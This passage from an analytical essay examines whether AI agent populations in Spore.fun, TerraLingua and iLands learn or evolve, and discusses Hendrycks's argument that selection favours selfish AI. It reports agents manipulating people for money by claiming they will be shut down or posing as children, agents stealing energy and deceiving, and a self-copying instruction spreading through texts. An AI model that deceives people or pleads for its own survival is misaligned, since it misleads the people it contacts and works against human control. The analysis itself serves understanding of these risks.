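Adam and Eve are a better candidate for change through experience. They had identical genomes and ran on the same language model, but after about two weeks they reacted differently to a proposal that people help design the agents' offspring. Adam posted that his children should have "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories, which had stored different conversations.

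That is plausible, but a language model can also give different answers to the same question with the same memory. One answer from each agent isn't enough to tell whether their memories or random variation caused the difference. Asking both agents the question many times, and then again after swapping their memories, would show which it was.

Tong then turned the two answers into policies. Adam's descendants would launch their coins without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept suggestions from people. If the agents' opinions did come from experience, their descendants inherited an acquired trait, but a human had to pass it on.

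The memories could also make an agent worse. Everything people said to an agent went into its memory, and trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it. Experience caused this change and the memory stored it, but the change didn't make the agent better, so it isn't learning in the sense used here.

### TerraLingua

Spore.fun reached only five generations. TerraLingua, a simulated world that the technology company Cognizant opened to the public in late July 2026, soon had far more. Its agents need energy instead of money to survive. Their offspring inherit a genome, and the agents also leave texts that later agents can read, copy and edit, so a family can pass on its habits through both.

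Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a family that wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations. Its founder's genome was empty except for a name. Another family, which the company traced through 117 generations, introduced breeding quotas and then wrote manifestos against them.

Cognizant says that nobody designed these behaviours, but the poetry came from a language model, which can write haiku without any evolution. The poetry persisted in the family because descendants read their ancestors' poems and continued the practice. This is cultural inheritance, and there is no sign yet that selection favoured it.

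To show selection, the company would have to compare how many descendants poets left with how many otherwise similar agents left. Suppose 50 families, each with a different hobby, share a world with room for a fixed number of agents, and luck alone decides which agents reproduce. One family will eventually make up the whole population. Its hobby will then look like the winning culture, although the hobby had no effect on the outcome. Cognizant chose its stories as some of the most remarkable of the week, so they are more likely to include accidents of this kind.

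The company planted a parody of scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models, and what happened to it shows how unpredictable cultural inheritance can be. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. Then 675 agents calling themselves Destroyers got rid of almost all of them. When somebody later introduced Omar Khayyam's *Rubaiyat*, it had five readers, and Cognizant mentions no school of followers. With so few initial readers, chance could account for much of the difference between the two texts' influence.

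The clearest case of selection in TerraLingua is among texts. One creed included an instruction to copy its message into everything the reader wrote, and it spread to 587 texts by 128 agents in seven families. Texts differed in whether they had such an instruction, copies retained it, and it led to more copies, so Lewontin's conditions hold. But a text can spread this way without benefiting its readers, much as the mutant particle in Lewontin's mould example multiplied within cells at the organism's expense.

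A smaller experiment in October used 16 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not breed. Cognizant's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) describes a Halloween village in which each step used one unit of energy and a piece of candy restored six. One house owner kept a public log in which he called a visiting mummy suspicious and later a confirmed deceiver. When the mummy dropped his grand manner and spoke plainly, the owner took this as further evidence of deception. A scarce resource and a lasting record were evidently not enough to correct his false belief.

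Two control worlds could make Cognizant much more informative. In the first, a neutral control, chance would decide which agents reproduce. In the second, offspring would inherit genomes but could not read old texts, which would show how much the culture depended on reading.

### iLands

PawLogic's iLands is much larger and uses real money. A user gives an agent a name, a personality and a purpose, and the agent works, trades and writes to people with considerable independence. Its budget is in "tokens", which here are units of credit, not pieces of text.

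The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the system in a post reproduced by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026). About 1,000 tokens cover $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so without further income the smallest budget lasts about 13 days and the largest about 43. An agent that runs out of tokens goes into "Deep Rest", but PawLogic keeps the agent's history and belongings, and the agent can start again if it receives more tokens. An agent in Deep Rest is therefore more like one of Alchian's stranded drivers than a bankrupt agent in the arithmetic market.

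When Tang wrote the post, in or shortly before early September 2026, 173 of iLands' more than 27,000 agents (about 0.6%) were dormant. So few failures could mean that the agents were doing well, that most of them were new, or that somebody was topping them up.

Both explanations have some support. Mint (2026) reports that the company's website showed over 81,000 active agents on 25 September. If the two figures are comparable, at least two-thirds of those agents had joined within the previous few weeks, and many would still have been funded by their starting budgets.

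Tang said that users still bought about 80% of the agents' tokens, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a report on iLands that *Nature* published the same day. Tang also posted that the company was covering much of the computing cost. At average spending, an owner can keep an agent running for about $7 a month even if it earns nothing.

Agents can also survive without selling their work. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), a Croatian user's account, says that owners ask friends to join with a referral code so that their agents can stay active longer. A group of agents called Sanctuary pooled tokens to rescue others close to dormancy. When PawLogic limited daily transfers, the group recorded debts and settled them later. The coordination is impressive, but every rescue weakens the connection between good work and survival.

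Some agents have earned money from outside. *The User-Generated Agent Network*, iLands' home page, mentions $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, $25 for a bass line, $100 for the rights to two songs and a $105 contract to improve a business's local visibility. At the average rate, a $25 payment would cover more than three months of computing if the agent could spend all of it that way, so a single sale could matter a great deal. But these are a few of the 20 agents the company features, and their sales are weak evidence of how the other tens of thousands are doing.

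The population may since have begun to shrink. Lider reported more than 90,000 active agents in October, and the home page showed 77,508 on 23 October. If both numbers are right, the active population fell by about 14% even though users could still create new agents. That would be elimination on a large scale, but it would not show that the market removed bad workers, because an agent also goes dormant when its owner gets bored.

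### Whether anything in iLands evolves

PawLogic advertises iLands as a place where agents and humans "co-evolve". Tang instead asks what changes when an agent's past stays with it. This question concerns learning during an agent's life, which fits what the company has built.

PawLogic describes agents that update their memories, turn successful methods into reusable skills and change whom they trust. It does not describe any step in which a profitable agent is copied. People create the agents one at a time, so a successful agent has no descendants and a failed one is not replaced by a better version of itself. By Lewontin's standard, iLands has variation and some differences in survival, but no heredity.

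Useful habits could still spread in less direct ways. Agents can exchange notes, and a user may imitate a featured agent when creating a new one. The company also plans to train the underlying model on the agents' records, so that every later agent could inherit something from the earlier ones. The results would depend heavily on which records it chose. Tang acknowledges that payment is a noisy signal. If the company measured success by payment, an email that persuaded somebody to give $20 out of pity would count as much as one that sold $20 worth of research.

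The company's one observation about learning is that agents on the same model diverged as they accumulated different jobs, partners and losses. As with Adam and Eve, this shows at most that the agents' histories influenced them. Erasing some agents' notes, as in the test suggested for Vending-Bench 2, would show whether the experience had made them better at their work.

### Where the appeals for money came from

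In September, people outside the platform started to complain about its agents. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the agents' offers to journalists, including a $20 fact check and descriptions of scenes from surveillance cameras. The philosopher Jeff Sebo estimated that he had received 40 emails in a week, most of which asked for money in some form. An agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and said the money would help it survive. The statistician Adrian Barnett turned down a request for data on possibly fraudulent papers because he did not know where the data would end up.

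*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some agents begging for money said they would be shut down without it, and that some pretended to be children. "Learned" in the title is a strong word, since the behaviour could have come from selection, the agents' own experience or the language models.

Selection is the least likely source of such appeals, because no agent left copies and few had been eliminated. If half of the 27,000 agents in Tang's post had written such appeals, and all 173 dormant agents had come from the other half, the share of active agents that wrote them would have risen only from 50% to 50.3%.

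The agents could learn from experience only if some of their appeals worked, and most seem to have failed. Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos e intentan cobrar* (2026) reports that an agent called Yun said it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Another agent offered Koebler a story about how agents were finding almost no buyers for what they sold.

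Agents may have imitated a rare success, though. Tom's Guide's *ai agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes an email asking the philosopher Toby Ord to pay for an agent's continued existence. The iLands home page says that an agent named Zack Addy wrote to Ord, who shared the letter, and that Zack became the first agent with verified dollar earnings. If other agents or their owners heard about this, they had a reason to try it too.

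The best evidence suggests that the agents' behaviour comes from their models. In March 2026, months before iLands opened, researchers received emails from an agent that a Stanford student, Alexander Yue, had built in 306 lines of code. Fast Company Middle East reports that Yue gave it a memory, web access and a limited balance of credits, and told it to decide what it wanted to do. It noticed that its resources were limited, read philosophy papers and wrote to researchers. There was no population of agents to select from, so selection could not have produced this behaviour.

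An agent may also look for money simply because somebody told it to. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that described itself as an instance of Claude. According to the email, the agent had $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to raise this to $10.

Tang told Sebo that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the iLands emails, and the company added a way to unsubscribe. The review may be right, but the agents hardly needed an instruction. Tang's post says they are there to earn their own living, and the company runs a "First Paycheck" programme. A model trained on thousands of fundraising letters, with access to its falling balance and to email, can write an appeal without being told to.

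The co-founder Lijin Chen told *Nature* that she had not expected agents to look for research partners and knew of no such partnership that had succeeded. Her surprise isn't evidence that the agents learned to do this on the platform, because a model can have abilities its users don't expect.

PawLogic could test this fairly cheaply by creating new agents with the usual models and budgets but keeping them away from the other agents and their notes. If these agents wrote as many appeals in their first days as the older ones do, learning on the platform would not be needed to explain the appeals. The number of appeals per agent matters more than the total, which would have risen anyway as the population grew.

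The same test would help explain another habit. Lider's agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the article says that iLands agents often choose this model to live more cheaply and for longer. They may have learned this from experience, but an agent that can compare prices could work it out on its first day. If the cheaper model also does worse work, agents that switch to it to save money will do worse work too.

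### Natural selection or domestication

These projects bear on a dispute about whether competition among AI systems is natural selection in Darwin's sense. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that it is, because AI systems differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that competing companies and armies will tend to adopt systems that act with less supervision. People make each of these decisions, but those who decide against such systems are at a disadvantage. Over many rounds, he expects selfish traits such as deception and the pursuit of power to accumulate.

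The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this process looks more like domestication, though they grant that it meets a minimal definition of natural selection. Wolves became sheepdogs because people chose which animals to breed and preferred obedient ones, not because the animals competed freely in the wild. If people likewise select AI systems for desirable traits, even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich accept that feral systems, which reproduce without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

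Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings. Boudry objected to their account in *PNAS* in 2026, and they replied. Much of the practical disagreement is about how long people can keep AI in the breeder setting.

The live cases suggest that it is hard to say what counts as domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, which requires somebody who cares about the offspring's traits. People were involved in Spore.fun at every stage, but the traders who decided which agents reproduced were not breeding for any trait. They bought coins hoping to sell them for more, and new agents were a side effect. Paying customers often will not care about the offspring's traits either.

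Spore.fun was not a good example of Darwinian evolution either. Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. One of his criteria is how far reproductive success depends on an individual's own characteristics. A child agent that prospers because its parent is famous does poorly on this criterion.

iLands currently resembles keeping pets without breeding them. Owners decide which agents to support, and those with enough charm may last for years, but their charm dies with them. If PawLogic started copying the agents whose owners spent the most, traits that make people pay would accumulate. These might include helpfulness and good humour, but also a talent for sounding desperate. An agent could be perfectly docile and still be very good at making its owner feel guilty. Domestication favours whatever the person choosing can see and likes, and this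 may differ from what would be good for that person.

TerraLingua is closer to an ecosystem, although Cognizant sets its rules and can switch it off. It also has enough generations to test part of Hendrycks's argument, that competition breeds selfishness. Cognizant could put early and late members of the same families into a fresh world, without the old texts, and count how often they steal energy or deceive their neighbours. If the argument is right, the later agents should do this more often than their ancestors and more often than agents from a neutral control. Reports of individual thefts aren't enough to test this. One thief robbed a newborn agent within the first week, so its behaviour might have been there from the start.

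For the same reason, the begging emails are poor evidence for Hendrycks's prediction that selection will favour systems that act to preserve themselves. The agents in iLands asked for help to survive without any such selection. Self-preserving behaviour could even spread faster than his argument suggests. If models have already learned it from human writing, selection would only have to make it more common.

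The feral case would require agents to control their own reproduction. Spore.fun went furthest toward this. Its agents paid for their own computing and started their own offspring, and they ran inside hardware that kept their private keys from outsiders. But they still needed X to find buyers, and X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative. The developers also kept a kill switch.
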